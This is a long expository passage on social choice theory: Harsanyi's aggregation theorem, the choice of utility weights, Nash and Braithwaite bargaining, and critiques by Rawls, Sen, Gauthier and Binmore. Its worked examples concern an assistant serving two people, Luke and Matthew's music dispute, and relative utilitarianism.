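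Harsanyi's own proof assumed that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Ben, though he spelled this out only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless in ethics, where we can discuss merely possible situations. The proof by convexity doesn't need this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. For instance, if Ann and Ben wanted exactly the same things, only the total of their two weights would matter. Everyone must also agree on the probabilities, because the premises generally contradict one another when people differ in both beliefs and tastes.

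### Where equality comes from

The group in the example met every premise with weights of 4 and 3, so the theorem does not require equal weights. Harsanyi accepted in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that further postulates could settle people's relative weights only as far as comparisons between their utilities have an objective basis. In later work he chose units for the utility functions that made the weights equal. Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this step. They have a point, since changing the units can make any weights equal, and the group with weights of 4 and 3 would still favour Ann exactly as much as before.

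Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from a separate premise, the Principle of Impartiality. Under this principle, an outcome becomes neither better nor worse when people trade places and the levels of well-being stay the same.

Suppose that Ann at 8 is exactly as well off as Ben at 8, and that the same holds at 6. Then (8, 6) and (6, 8) differ only in who has which level. The group with weights of 4 and 3 values them at 50 and 48, so it violates the principle. To value them equally it needs

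8w₁ + 6w₂ = 6w₁ + 8w₂,

which means that w₁ = w₂.

Ann's unit is arbitrary, though, so let's see what becomes of "equal" when somebody doubles her numbers. The outcome (8, 6) is now written (16, 6), and the outcome with the levels swapped is written (12, 8). Impartiality requires

16w₁ + 6w₂ = 12w₁ + 8w₂,

so w₂ must be twice w₁. On the new scale, the impartial weights are 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben, and the assistant chooses the same policy as before. A designer who insisted on writing 1 and 1 would double Ann's influence and move the policy to (8.94, 4.47) in the old units. Equal multipliers treat people equally only when equal numbers already stand for equal levels.

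The principle needs little information about those levels. Matching Ann's situation with Ben's at two points was enough. Nobody had to say how much better an 8 is than a 6, because preferences over gambles and the aggregation theorem determine the rest. But preferences over gambles cannot establish those matches because, as Harsanyi observed, even people with identical preferences over gambles may be at different levels of utility.

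Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made the related complaint that the weights should be determined independently of the utility functions, whereas Harsanyi's theorem starts from one fixed list of functions. With only one list, the group cannot consider whether it would treat Ann and Ben alike if they exchanged preferences. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) therefore studies rules that produce a group ranking for every possible list. His rules rank two policies equally when everyone is indifferent between them, produce rankings that satisfy expected utility theory, and compare any two policies using only the people's utilities from those two. If the options are varied enough, such a rule must use the same weights for every list, and a further requirement of symmetry makes the weights equal. This answers Sen's complaint about dependence on the list, but Ann's unit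 remains as arbitrary as before. The rule treats the numbers it receives as comparable, and doubling Ann's numbers creates a different list, for which the rule may choose a different policy.

Harsanyi thought people could not avoid comparing one person's gains with another's. He argued that somebody whose moral choices are rational and impartial acts as if they had made such comparisons, just as somebody whose choices are consistent acts as if they assigned a probability to every hypothesis, even when they have little evidence. Philosophers still disagree about how the theorem is related to these comparisons. John Broome thinks it presupposes them, and Richard Jeffrey thought they could be derived from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who argues that neither is true. Once the assistant's code contains fixed weights, somebody has in effect decided how Ann's gains compare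 with Ben's, perhaps without noticing.

### What equal weights do for Ann and Ben

Now suppose that the original scales are comparable. The equal-weight sum a + b is then largest at (7.07, 7.07), where it is 14.14. The table compares this rule's outcomes with those of Nash's rule, in the original units, when the example changes.

| Change to the basic example | Equal-weight sum | Nash's outcome |
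|---|---|---|
| None | (7.07, 7.07) | (7.07, 7.07) |
| Ann gets 3.5 if there is no agreement | (7.07, 7.07) | (8, 6) |
| Ben gets 5 if there is no agreement | (7.07, 7.07) | (5.4, 8.4) |
| Ann gets 8 if there is no agreement | (7.07, 7.07) | (9.35, 3.55) |
| Somebody doubles Ann's utility numbers | (8.94, 4.47) | (7.07, 7.07) |

Nash's outcome depends on what each person would get without an agreement, so Ann can gain under his rule by improving her own alternatives or worsening Ben's. The sum of utilities doesn't depend on these fallbacks, but it does depend on the units used for each person's utility, which don't affect Nash's outcome. If the assistant relies on the numbers people report, Ann can therefore gain under the sum by inflating hers.

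When Ann can get 8 alone, maximizing the equal-weight sum gives her less than that. A reader of *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a popular account of the theorem, points out that adding utilities can leave people below their disagreement outcome. If Ann is free to leave, she will, and then she gets 8 and Ben gets 0. The total falls from 14.14 to 8, and Ben bears the whole loss.

A designer who wants the largest total but can't hold Ann to the arrangement should offer (8, 6) instead, because its total of 14 is the highest of any policy that keeps her. Nash's outcome would also keep her, but its total is only 12.9. The bargaining models that treat Ann's other assistant as an outside option predict the same outcome, but for a different reason. Here, her alternative limits what the assistant can achieve, but a unit of utility for her still counts as much as a unit for Ben.

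### Diamond's objection: a fair toss

Suppose the assistant has time for one errand today. Running Ann's errand is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and running Ben's is worth 0 to Ann and 10 to Ben. The equal-weight sum is 10 either way, and its expected value is also 10 if the assistant tosses a coin to choose. Yet tossing a coin seems fairer than just running Ann's errand, because it gives Ben a chance.

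The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to attack the premise that a group ranking must satisfy expected utility theory. He accepted the theory's independence condition for a person's own choices but rejected it for society's. If (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, independence implies that replacing one with the other inside a lottery makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Replacing (0, 10) with (10, 0) turns the coin toss into a certain win for Ann, so under independence the two must be equally good. Nash's product, applied to expected gains, is also higher for the coin toss, which Diamond preferred. It is 25 for the coin toss and 0 for either errand on its own.

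Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he doubted randomising made anything fairer. Even if it did, he argued, a great lottery before birth had already given everybody an equal chance of being anyone. This is unlikely to satisfy Ben if his errands never get done, because that lottery is a thought experiment and the assistant could toss a real coin.

A better reply concerns what happens after the toss. Suppose Ann wins. The assistant can now run her errand or toss again, and if a toss was better than a certain win for Ann before, it should still be better now. To stop the assistant from tossing forever, Diamond's supporters must say that the first toss has already given Ben his fair chance. That is sensible, but it makes the history of a decision part of its value. Harsanyi's supporters can then count that history as part of the outcome. If Ben minds losing without a chance, Ann's errand after a fair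 toss might be worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Ben, while the same errand without a toss is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben. The sum then favours the toss, and the axioms still hold. This works only if the procedure matters to Ben. Someone who thinks Ben is owed a toss even if he doesn't care about it still has to give up independence.

Concern for equality can also be a reason to doubt the unanimity premise. Compare a coin toss between (7, 7) and (0, 0) with a coin toss between (7, 0) and (0, 7). Each person has an even chance of 7 in both, so both people are indifferent, and the premise requires the group to be indifferent too. But the second toss is certain to leave one person with 7 and the other with nothing. The proof in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk depends on this kind of swap, because it lets them value a benefit to one person separately from a benefit to the other. People who care about equality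 in the final outcome may therefore want to respect unanimity about certain outcomes but not about gambles. One objection to this position is that neither Ann nor Ben would give up anything to have their fortunes rise and fall together. Harsanyi wanted ethics to exclude interests that belong to no individual, and a preference for the first toss seems to rest on such an interest.

### Rawls's objection: the worst place

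In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls made famous a similar thought experiment, in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance that hides their own position. Rawls thought they should not assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. He proposed the maximin rule instead, which selects the arrangement whose worst-off position is best. On the full quarter disc, maximin also leads to (7.07, 7.07). But if the only policies were worth (9, 1) and (4.5, 4.5), Clara would choose (9, 1) for its higher average, while someone following maximin would choose (4.5, 4.5).

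Many people would side with Rawls there, but they might hesitate if the policies were worth (9, 4.3) and (4.4, 4.4). Maximin would then favor the second policy, which leaves Ann 4.6 worse off and Ben only 0.1 better off. Harsanyi argued in 1975 that nobody could live by maximin, because someone who considered only the worst possible outcome could never cross a street. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find Harsanyi's response persuasive and call Rawls's grounds for excluding probabilities spurious.

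Rawls's doubt about the equal probabilities is harder to dismiss. Mongin and Pivato distinguish two justifications for them. If Clara assigns one half to each person because she knows nothing about where she will end up, it is fair to ask why ignorance should lead to those numbers. Observers who held other probabilities would arrive at different weights. If the probabilities are equal because each person ought to count equally, the problem disappears, but then the argument assumes the equality it was supposed to prove. Harsanyi believed that the average followed "without any additional ethical postulates", as *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes him. For someone designing an assistant, it is probably more honest to treat the equal chances as an ethical premise, which is acceptable but needs to be defended on ethical grounds.

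An observer can also keep the probabilities and still be more cautious than Harsanyi allows. Some later versions of the theorem separate the risk of being Ann or Ben from the risks within each of their lives. An observer who especially dislikes not knowing who she will be might add up the square roots of the utilities. The totals are 4 for (9, 1) and about 4.2 for (4.5, 4.5), so she agrees with Rawls. But they are about 5.1 for (9, 4.3) and 4.2 for (4.4, 4.4), so in that case she agrees with Harsanyi. Prasanta Pattanaik had noticed the underlying difficulty in 1968, which is that how much risk to accept is a matter of temperament, so impartial observers with different temperaments can recommend different rules.

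### Sen and Weymark's objection: what the numbers measure

Suppose Ann would rather have 500 dollars for certain than an even chance of 1,000 dollars or nothing. Her utility for 500 dollars is then more than halfway between her utilities for nothing and for 1,000. This reflects only her choice to turn down the gamble, so it doesn't show that the first 500 dollars would do more for her than the next 500. If all her utilities are positive, we could cube the number for every lottery and still rank the lotteries in the same order, although a lottery's number would no longer be the expected value of its outcomes' numbers. Sen objected that a convenient way of representing choices under risk need not measure how well off anybody is, which is what utilitarianism is about. A 1991 survey by the economist John Weymark brought wide attention to the dispute, and many welfare economists came to agree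 with Sen.

The quarter disc shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the frontier policies involve no risk, and each person's well-being is the square of their utility. Ann is then cautious about well-being, so she would accept a certain 25 units in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. Her utility is 5 for 25 units, halfway between 0 for nothing and 10 for 100 units. Total well-being, a² + b², is 100 everywhere on the frontier. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would therefore be indifferent among all the frontier policies, including the two that leave one person with nothing. Harsanyi's sum picks (7.07, 7.07) because, on these assumptions, it gives priority to gains for people who are worse off. Philosophers call that view prioritarianism and treat it as a rival to utilitarianism.

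But adding up well-being ignores a preference that Ann and Ben share. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) also has an expected total of 100 units of well-being, so the utilitarian is indifferent between that toss and a certain (7.07, 7.07). Ann and Ben both prefer the certain policy, because it gives each of them a utility of 7.07, while the toss gives each an expected utility of 5. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises has to add utilities, whether or not the result should be called utilitarianism. This reply seems strong for an assistant that should act on what its principals want, although it doesn't show how to compare a unit of Ann's utility with a unit of Ben's.

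Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say that turning the theorem into an argument for utilitarianism proper requires Bernoulli's Hypothesis, which states that a gamble is as good for a person as its expected well-being. They admit that the hypothesis looks implausible, since it implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing it all is no worse than keeping what one has. They defend it indirectly, starting from impartiality, which together with the theorem implies that everybody's utility depends on well-being in the same way, and therefore that everybody has the same attitude to risk. They suggest that if everybody must share one attitude, risk neutrality is the natural choice because it is symmetrical. But people differ in how much risk they accept, and someone who thinks those differences are legitimate could just as well take the implication that everybody shares one attitude as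 a reason to doubt the premises.

Broome proposes a different solution. Well-being may have no natural unit, just as "twice the size" has no single meaning for boxes until we say whether to measure their sides or their volume. We could then define equal steps in well-being as equal steps in utility, which would make Bernoulli's Hypothesis true by definition. But a definition can't show that those steps are the ones that matter morally, and we could define equal steps in other ways, such as by asking how many years in one state of health are worth one year in a better state. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that natural assumptions about welfare lead to a measure that differs from utility but still needs only choices or people's own comparisons as evidence. Replacing utility with this measure changes the analysis of social welfare.

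Mongin and Pivato think that some of Sen's followers claim too much. These utilities might not measure welfare, but it doesn't follow that they don't. Several sets of additional axioms would make them measures of welfare, and each set needs to be judged on its merits. Even without such axioms, the theorem restricts the group ranking. Whatever scales we use for Ann's and Ben's welfare, the group's ranking will come from transforming each person's number separately and adding the results. Trade-offs between Ann and Ben therefore never depend on how a third person is doing.

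The economist Marcus Fleming had started from that last property in 1952, in an argument that Harsanyi also endorsed and that doesn't involve gambles. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present it, we take a small improvement for Ann as the unit. We then divide everything Ben has into steps that each matter morally as much as that improvement, and do the same for a third person, Cat. A person's utility is the number of steps they have, and one outcome is better than another if it contains more steps in total. The method needs at least three people, so it can't settle a dispute between Ann and Ben alone. It also avoids the disagreement over risk only by requiring somebody to judge at the outset that a given step for Ben matters as much as the improvement for Ann.

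## 1955 to 2005: Should bargaining power count in a fair decision?

In December 1954 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used his inaugural lecture at Cambridge to settle a quarrel between two imaginary neighbours. Luke plays the piano, Matthew plays the trumpet, and each can hear the other through the wall. Braithwaite published the lecture in 1955, the year of Harsanyi's second argument for adding utilities. He was advising the two men on what would be fair rather than predicting how they would settle, and he gave more evenings of playing to the man with the stronger threat.

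### The pianist and the trumpeter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the following utilities for an evening, scaled from 0 for each man's worst outcome to 1 for his best.

| What happens | Luke (piano) | Matthew (trumpet) |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

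Each man would rather listen to the other than sit in silence or have both play at the same time. A sensible settlement therefore has exactly one of them playing each evening, and they disagree only about how to divide the evenings.

Braithwaite first needed a common unit. Luke's cautious plan is to play on a random quarter of the evenings. He then averages 3/8 whatever Matthew does, and no other plan guarantees him more. Matthew's cautious plan is to play on a random fifth, which guarantees him 1/5. Luke can also hold Matthew down to 1/5 by playing nine evenings in ten, and Matthew can hold Luke down to 3/8 by playing five in eight. Suppes (1958), in a review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains that Braithwaite assumed each man would gain equally by switching from his cautious plan to the one that holds the other down, if his neighbour stayed cautious. Luke's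 switch would raise his average by 0.368 and Matthew's would raise his by 0.307, so one of Matthew's units counts as 1.2 of Luke's.

Luke and Matthew next compete over relative advantage, which is Luke's utility minus 1.2 times Matthew's. It is 0.73 if Luke plays alone, 0.17 if neither plays, −0.13 if both play, and −0.70 if Matthew plays alone. Luke wants this number high and Matthew wants it low, and each does better by playing, whatever the other does. So both play, and the relative advantage is −0.13. The arbitrator then makes both men as well off as possible while keeping it at −0.13. This gives Matthew 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke the other 17. Each man is then better off by about 0.70 of Luke's units than when both play.

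The settlement includes no evenings of noise, but the possibility of noise still affects how the evenings are divided. Luke hates noise most and Matthew hates silence most, so Matthew has less to fear if they fail to agree. We can measure this effect by swapping the numbers Matthew assigns to silence and noise, so that he hates noise most too. His numbers for the evenings when one man plays alone stay the same, but Braithwaite's method now gives Matthew only 22 evenings and Luke 21. The table shows the same comparison for other rules, using noise as the disagreement point where a rule needs one.

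| Rule | Matthew's share of the evenings | His share if he hated noise most |
|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite's method | 60% | 51% |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule | 64% | 61% |
| Nash's rule | 93% | 86% |
| Equal-weight sum of the numbers as given | 100% | 100% |

The first three rules all favor Matthew because he minds the noise less. The sum doesn't depend on the noise, but it still gives him every evening, because Luke loses 1/2 and Matthew gains 7/9 when an evening passes from Luke to Matthew. It would give every evening to Luke if one unit of Luke's utility were worth more than 14/9 units of Matthew's. So ignoring threats doesn't necessarily help the person threatened.

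Suppes admired the attempt but doubted the common unit. Braithwaite had defended the unit with intricate geometry about a parabola, and Suppes didn't think two bachelors in a dispute would be much persuaded by that.

### Rawls and Sen object

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, accepted that such a theory might describe how rational, amoral egoists behave, but denied that it could analyse fairness. He changed the instruments in Braithwaite's example so that Matthew plays jazz on the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays violin sonatas at the same time. Matthew then loses nothing if they fail to agree, so Luke has nothing to offer him. On Braithwaite's analysis, it is fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes, even if a unit of utility for Luke is really worth ten of Matthew's.

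Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, objected that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He argued that a conception of justice must rank people's competing claims. Trial by combat also does this, by putting the winner's claim first, so Rawls added that the ranking must rest on facts about people that don't depend on their social position or capacity to intimidate.

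A defender of Braithwaite could object that this wins the argument by definition. The division of 26 evenings to 17 is a definite ranking, and many people accept wage agreements that reflect the two sides' bargaining strength. Rawls conceded that a definition cannot settle a fundamental question, and that the merit of his conditions depends on the theory built on them.

His diagnosis of the error is more persuasive. Braithwaite took the men's tastes and circumstances as he found them, so he never asked whether their starting point for bargaining was morally acceptable. Rawls's choice behind a veil of ignorance was meant to supply an acceptable starting point. Rawls later wrote, in a passage quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that accumulate in any society over time.

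Sen had made a similar objection to Nash's solution in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). When there is unemployment, workers may accept terrible wages because without a contract they might starve. Even if the bargain divides the gains symmetrically, we can still say that the employer exploited the workers because they had little bargaining power.

Suppose a day's work is worth 100 pounds to an employer whose utility is proportional to money, and the worker's utility is the square root of her daily income. If she would have 36 pounds a day without the job, Nash's rule sets her wage at about 66 pounds. If she would have nothing without it, the wage is about 33. She earns about half as much for the same work when she needs the job more. The employer hasn't threatened her, so a ban on threats would not raise her wage.

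### Harsanyi keeps the two questions apart

Harsanyi could accept 33 pounds as a prediction and still criticise it. In his 1955 paper, he attributed two sets of preferences to each person. The first is what the person actually prefers, for selfish or other reasons. The second, which he called ethical preferences, is what the person would prefer on impersonal grounds alone, in the possibly rare moments when they force themselves to be impartial.

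He later divided the theory of rational behaviour along the same lines. Decision theory covers one person pursuing their own utility. Game theory, which includes bargaining, covers several people who each pursue their own interests. Ethics covers the rational pursuit of the interests of society as a whole.

On this division, Nash's product is used to predict what the employer and the worker will agree on if both look after themselves. An impartial judge drafting a wage law considers instead how much good an extra pound would do each of them. The worker's poverty matters to the judge because it affects how much the worker would benefit from the money, not because it would lead her to settle for less.

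The same division explains why nobody can bargain behind Harsanyi's veil. Luke and Matthew haggle because each knows which instrument he plays. If neither knew, they would have the same information and the same aim, and either could choose for both. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark note in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008) that Rawls, strictly speaking, saw his version as bargaining among several people, though we can also read it as one observer's choice. In either version, nobody knows enough about their own position to use it as a threat.

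Harsanyi's division is clear, but it doesn't explain why Matthew should obey the judge if he could get more evenings by refusing. David Gauthier and Ken Binmore both thought a theory of fairness had to explain this.

### Gauthier rules out harm before the bargain

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) treats morality as a rational and impartial constraint on self-interest. When everyone pursues their own advantage, the outcome can be worse for all of them than some alternative, so they have reason to agree on limits. To choose an agreement, Gauthier divides each person's gain by the largest gain that person could have had, and makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. For two people, this is Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

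Gauthier ruled out using what people could get by force as the starting point for the bargain. Under his proviso, nobody may improve their own position through dealings that leave someone else worse off than they would have been if the first person had been absent. He illustrated this with a society of masters and slaves. Both groups could gain, it seems, if the slaves served willingly and the masters stopped spending resources on coercion. But once the coercion ended, the former slaves would have no reason to go on serving, so an agreement that took slavery as its starting point would not last.

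The proviso rules out Ben's threat to worsen Ann's position by locking the shared accounts, so the bargain starts from (3.5, 0) again. Ann still benefits from her cheaper assistant, because she would have it even if Ben didn't exist.

Luke and Matthew are a harder case. Once Luke has started playing, Matthew would get 2/9 from listening and only 1/9 from joining in. Joining in hurts both of them, so it makes sense only as a threat, and the same is true of Luke when Matthew is playing. Gauthier therefore has good reason to reject the noise of both playing as a starting point, but it is unclear what should replace it. We could start from what each man would have if the other didn't exist, but each would then play every evening, and no division of the evenings can give both of them that. We could also start from what each can guarantee himself, which is 3/8 for Luke and 1/5 for Matthew. Gauthier's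 rule would then give Matthew about 55 per cent of the evenings, compared with 64 per cent when it starts from the noise.

The proviso does even less for Sen's worker. She would be just as poor if the employer had never existed, so it leaves her fallback unchanged. Gauthier's rule sets her wage at about 38 pounds if she has nothing and 66 pounds if she has 36 pounds a day. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls the theory partial because it covers only the gains from joint endeavours. Under the theory, somebody who can add nothing to those gains has no claim to a share of them.

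Gauthier did intend to justify the resulting inequalities, and part of his case concerns compliance. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, he argued that people can do better over time by being disposed to cooperate with other cooperators, even when cheating would benefit them. Critics doubt that we can reliably tell who has this disposition. But even if the argument works, it shows only that the worker has a reason to keep an agreement once she has accepted it. To justify letting her poverty lower her wage, Gauthier relies on a separate claim, that people may keep whatever they could have had without each other. Someone who thinks her poverty is unjust has no reason to accept that claim.

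### Binmore asks which norms would last

Binmore set out his theory in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) and in *Natural Justice* (2005). He regards a fairness norm as a device for coordinating on one of many stable arrangements. An arrangement is stable if nobody can gain by departing from it alone, given how everyone else would respond. No outside power enforces the rules of a whole society, so a norm won't last if it requires powerful people to give up more than they would lose by ignoring it.

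Binmore thinks people actually use something like the veil of ignorance when they ask how they would like a deal if they were on the other side of it. What they agree on depends on how the agreement is enforced. Suppose Ann and Ben's assistant has only two policies. On a common scale, the first is worth 9 to Ann and 4 to Ben, the second is worth 6 to each, and having no assistant is worth 0 to each. Someone with an even chance of being Ann or Ben expects 6.5 from the first policy and 6 from the second. If an outside authority will enforce the choice, both should agree to the first, as Harsanyi would recommend.

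Without an authority, whoever turns out to be Ben gets 4 and wants to draw again, and he can appeal to the same reasoning that led him to accept the first draw. Diamond's supporters had a similar problem explaining why the assistant shouldn't keep tossing its coin. Only (6, 6) leaves nobody wanting another draw. Binmore therefore arrives at Harsanyi's sum when an authority can enforce agreements, and at equal gains, which is closer to Rawls, when people have to police the agreement themselves.

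Binmore argues that the common scale in this example comes from culture. People learn from those around them how to compare one person's gains with another's, and these standards change over time in response to what people can get by bargaining. In the case where Ann would get 3.5 without an agreement, Nash's outcome is (8, 6), so she gains 4.5 and Ben gains 6. If everyone comes to count Ann's units at 4 and Ben's at 3, each has gained 18, and the weighted sum 4a + 3b is also at its largest. By that society's standards, Ben would get the same (8, 6) whether he appealed to Harsanyi's rule, which maximizes the total, or Rawls's, which here equalizes the gains, even though the weights came from Ann's bargaining position.

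Brian Skyrms's evolutionary model gives some support to the idea that fairness norms can arise without a designer. In the model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replicates, people meet in random pairs and each claims a third, a half or two thirds of a good. They get what they claim if the two claims add up to no more than the whole, and nothing otherwise. More successful claims become more common. In 200 runs from random starting points, most populations ended with everybody claiming half. When people were somewhat more likely to meet others who made the same claim, every population did.

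But the people in this model are interchangeable, and none has a better fallback than the others, so the model doesn't show what would happen between Sen's worker and her employer. Even among equals, a population can get stuck with half the people claiming a third and the other half claiming two thirds. Both groups then average a third, and a newcomer who claims half would average only a quarter. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson also found that almost any norm, even a bad one, can become stable if enough people are willing to punish those who break it.

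Binmore's theory predicts the effect of power without justifying it, and he would probably think it a mistake to ask for a further justification. His point about stability still limits what a judge can usefully recommend, because Ann may leave if the equal-weight sum gives her less than she could get elsewhere.

### Arbitrators and contracts

In 1992 Binmore wrote that some authors misunderstand Nash when they read his axioms as criteria for fair arbitration. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, agrees about the axioms but argues that Nash's outcome is fair for another reason. Applied to Ann and Ben, his argument starts with an arbitrator who does not know how Ann's units compare with Ben's. The arbitrator wants to avoid any outcome if another available outcome would be better for both people, either as it stands or after they swap gains.

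Suppose neither Ann nor Ben has anything to fall back on, and the arbitrator picks a policy that gives Ann 9 and Ben 4.36, each in their own units, instead of one that gives them 7.07 each. One of Ann's units may turn out to be worth only 0.7 of Ben's. In Ben's units, the chosen policy then gives Ann 6.3 and Ben 4.36, while the other would have given Ann 4.95 and Ben 7.07. If Ann and Ben swapped their gains under the other policy, Ann would have 7.07 and Ben 4.95, and both would do better than under the arbitrator's choice.

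The same can happen to any outcome whose product of gains is not the largest. Write s and t for Ann's and Ben's gains from the chosen policy, and g and h for their gains from an alternative. If one of Ann's units is worth r of Ben's, the traded gains are h for Ann and rg for Ben. They beat rs and t if

t/g < r < h/s.

Some exchange rate lies in this range exactly when st is less than gh. Only the outcome with the largest product is safe at every exchange rate, so an arbitrator who cannot compare the units has a good reason to choose it.

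Mariotti's argument is about gains over the disagreement point, though, and takes that point as given, so Sen's worker can still end up with 33 pounds. Mariotti also says that an arbitrator who knew how much playing meant to each of two musicians should use that knowledge. The theorem therefore supports Nash's product for an arbitrator who has a fair starting point and no common scale for comparing people's gains.

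A negotiated contract is different because it needs everyone's consent. Even if an impartial author writes it, Ann must get at least as much as her alternative would give her, but this doesn't settle how to divide what is left above that minimum. An arbitrator whose decision binds both people doesn't have to give Ann even the minimum, and must decide which facts about the two people give them a claim.

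Rewarding threats would also give people a reason to acquire or fake them. The same worry returned in the 2020s over threats against AI systems that combine several people's interests. Matthew gets four more evenings out of every 43 if Braithwaite believes Matthew minds noise less than silence. If he and Luke were negotiating a contract, Luke might have to concede those evenings to get Matthew's signature. But they asked an arbitrator what would be fair, and Matthew's tolerance for noise is a poor reason to take four evenings from Luke.

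## 1959 to 2021: What equal weights mean without a common scale

Harsanyi's impartial judge counts a unit of Ann's utility the same as a unit of Ben's, so somebody has to decide how large each person's unit is. Their preferences over gambles don't settle this. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) describes two attempts to set the units by measurement. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest improvement a person can notice should have the same value for everyone. Some later researchers took people's answers to happiness surveys as direct measures of utility. Both methods assume that Ann's perceptions are comparable with Ben's, an assumption economists still dispute.

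The alternative is a normalisation, a rule that puts different people's utility functions on one scale using only their preferences and some agreed reference points. A normalisation determines which of Ann's and Ben's gains count as equal, but it can't show whether Ann enjoys her holiday more than Ben enjoys his. The rules below differ in which gains they count as equal.

### From worst to best

The best-known normalisation gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gave its name to the rule that adds up utilities on this scale. Kenneth Arrow had already credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, and the mathematician John Isbell defended it in 1959.

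Relative utilitarianism treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for everybody. In the basic example, Ann's and Ben's utilities both run from 0 to 10, so the rule divides both by 10 and picks (7.07, 7.07). If somebody doubles Ann's numbers, the rule divides hers by 20 and the policy stays the same. Maximizing the sum on this scale, like maximizing Nash's product, therefore gives the same policy whatever the original units.

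Ann can no longer gain by multiplying all her numbers, but she can still gain by misreporting those between 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant can choose a policy worth (1, 0) on the 0-to-1 scales, another worth (0, 1), a compromise worth (0.7, 0.6) or a lopsided policy worth (0.95, 0.2). The compromise has the largest total, 1.3. If Ann claims it is worth only 0.5 to her, its total falls to 1.1, and the assistant picks the lopsided policy, whose total is 1.15.

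A more basic objection is that one person's best outcome may matter far more than another's. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the example of small gambles over one dollar between a rich person and a poor one. Similarly, if the only possible errands are collecting Ann's dry cleaning and Ben's medicine, the two errands tie under the rule.

According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, Isbell and other advocates replied that the rule treats everyone's best outcome as equivalent, and likewise everyone's worst, as a matter of fairness, without assuming anything about how much people enjoy them. The economist Uzi Segal expressed this idea in the title of a 2000 paper, *Let's Agree that All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*. Elections are similar, since a voter who cares a great deal gets no extra ballot. This is a good reply when nobody can tell who cares more, but a poor one for an assistant that knows what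 the medicine is for.

Dhillon and Mertens supported the rule with axioms adapted from Arrow, who had proved that no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One of those conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes the group's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. (Nash's axiom of the same name is a different condition.) Arrow's condition discards information about how strongly people feel, because the assistant can learn that Ben wants his medicine more than Ann wants her dry cleaning only by seeing how each of them compares these errands with other things. Dhillon and Mertens therefore removed the requirement that the group ignore the intensity of preferences, and showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies their weakened axioms.

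### When an option disappears

The 0-to-1 scale depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose policy X is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and policy Y is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben. With equal weights, the two policies tie. If the provider then adds policy Z, which is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben, Ann's numbers have to be divided by 10 to fit the scale. X is now worth only 0.1 to her, so Y beats X, even though neither person's preferences between X and Y have changed.

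| Policy | Original utilities (Ann, Ben) | Total without Z on the list | Total with Z on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Y | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Z | (10, 0) | not on the list | 1 |

Then the provider withdraws Z. If the assistant keeps the scale it has already worked out, X scores 0.1 and Y scores 1, so it chooses Y, as Ben wants. Neither of them has changed their mind about X or Y. Ann loses because there is something she would have liked much more and can't have. The assistant could instead recalculate the scale and restore the tie, but then its comparison of X and Y would change every time Z was added or withdrawn. Arrow raised this kind of objection in 1951.

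Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that each of these responses follows from its own set of axioms. Both sets require the group's ranking to satisfy expected utility theory, respect unanimity and not depend on who holds which preferences. Arrow also required that preferences about unavailable options not affect the ranking of the available ones, and that withdrawing an option not change how the rest compare. No rule meets all these requirements. Peitler and Schlag think Arrow's two are too strict because they make the group ignore useful information, so each of their sets of axioms weakens one of them.

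They still limit what the group may take into account, so they don't drop either condition completely. An option may influence the ranking of the others only if somebody values it more than all of them or less than all of them. Z can matter because Ann prefers it to any mixture of X and Y, but an option worth 0.5 to each person could not. If withdrawing an option may change the ranking, the axioms lead to a 0-to-1 scale calculated from the available options. If unavailable options may affect the ranking, the scale is calculated from all possible outcomes. For two people, the proofs assume at least eight possible outcomes.

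Defenders of the 0-to-1 rule can therefore reply that the scale should be fixed once, on a wide set of outcomes. Suppose the best imaginable outcome is worth 100 to both Ann and Ben on the original scales. Then X and Y each score 0.01, and they tie whether or not Z is available.

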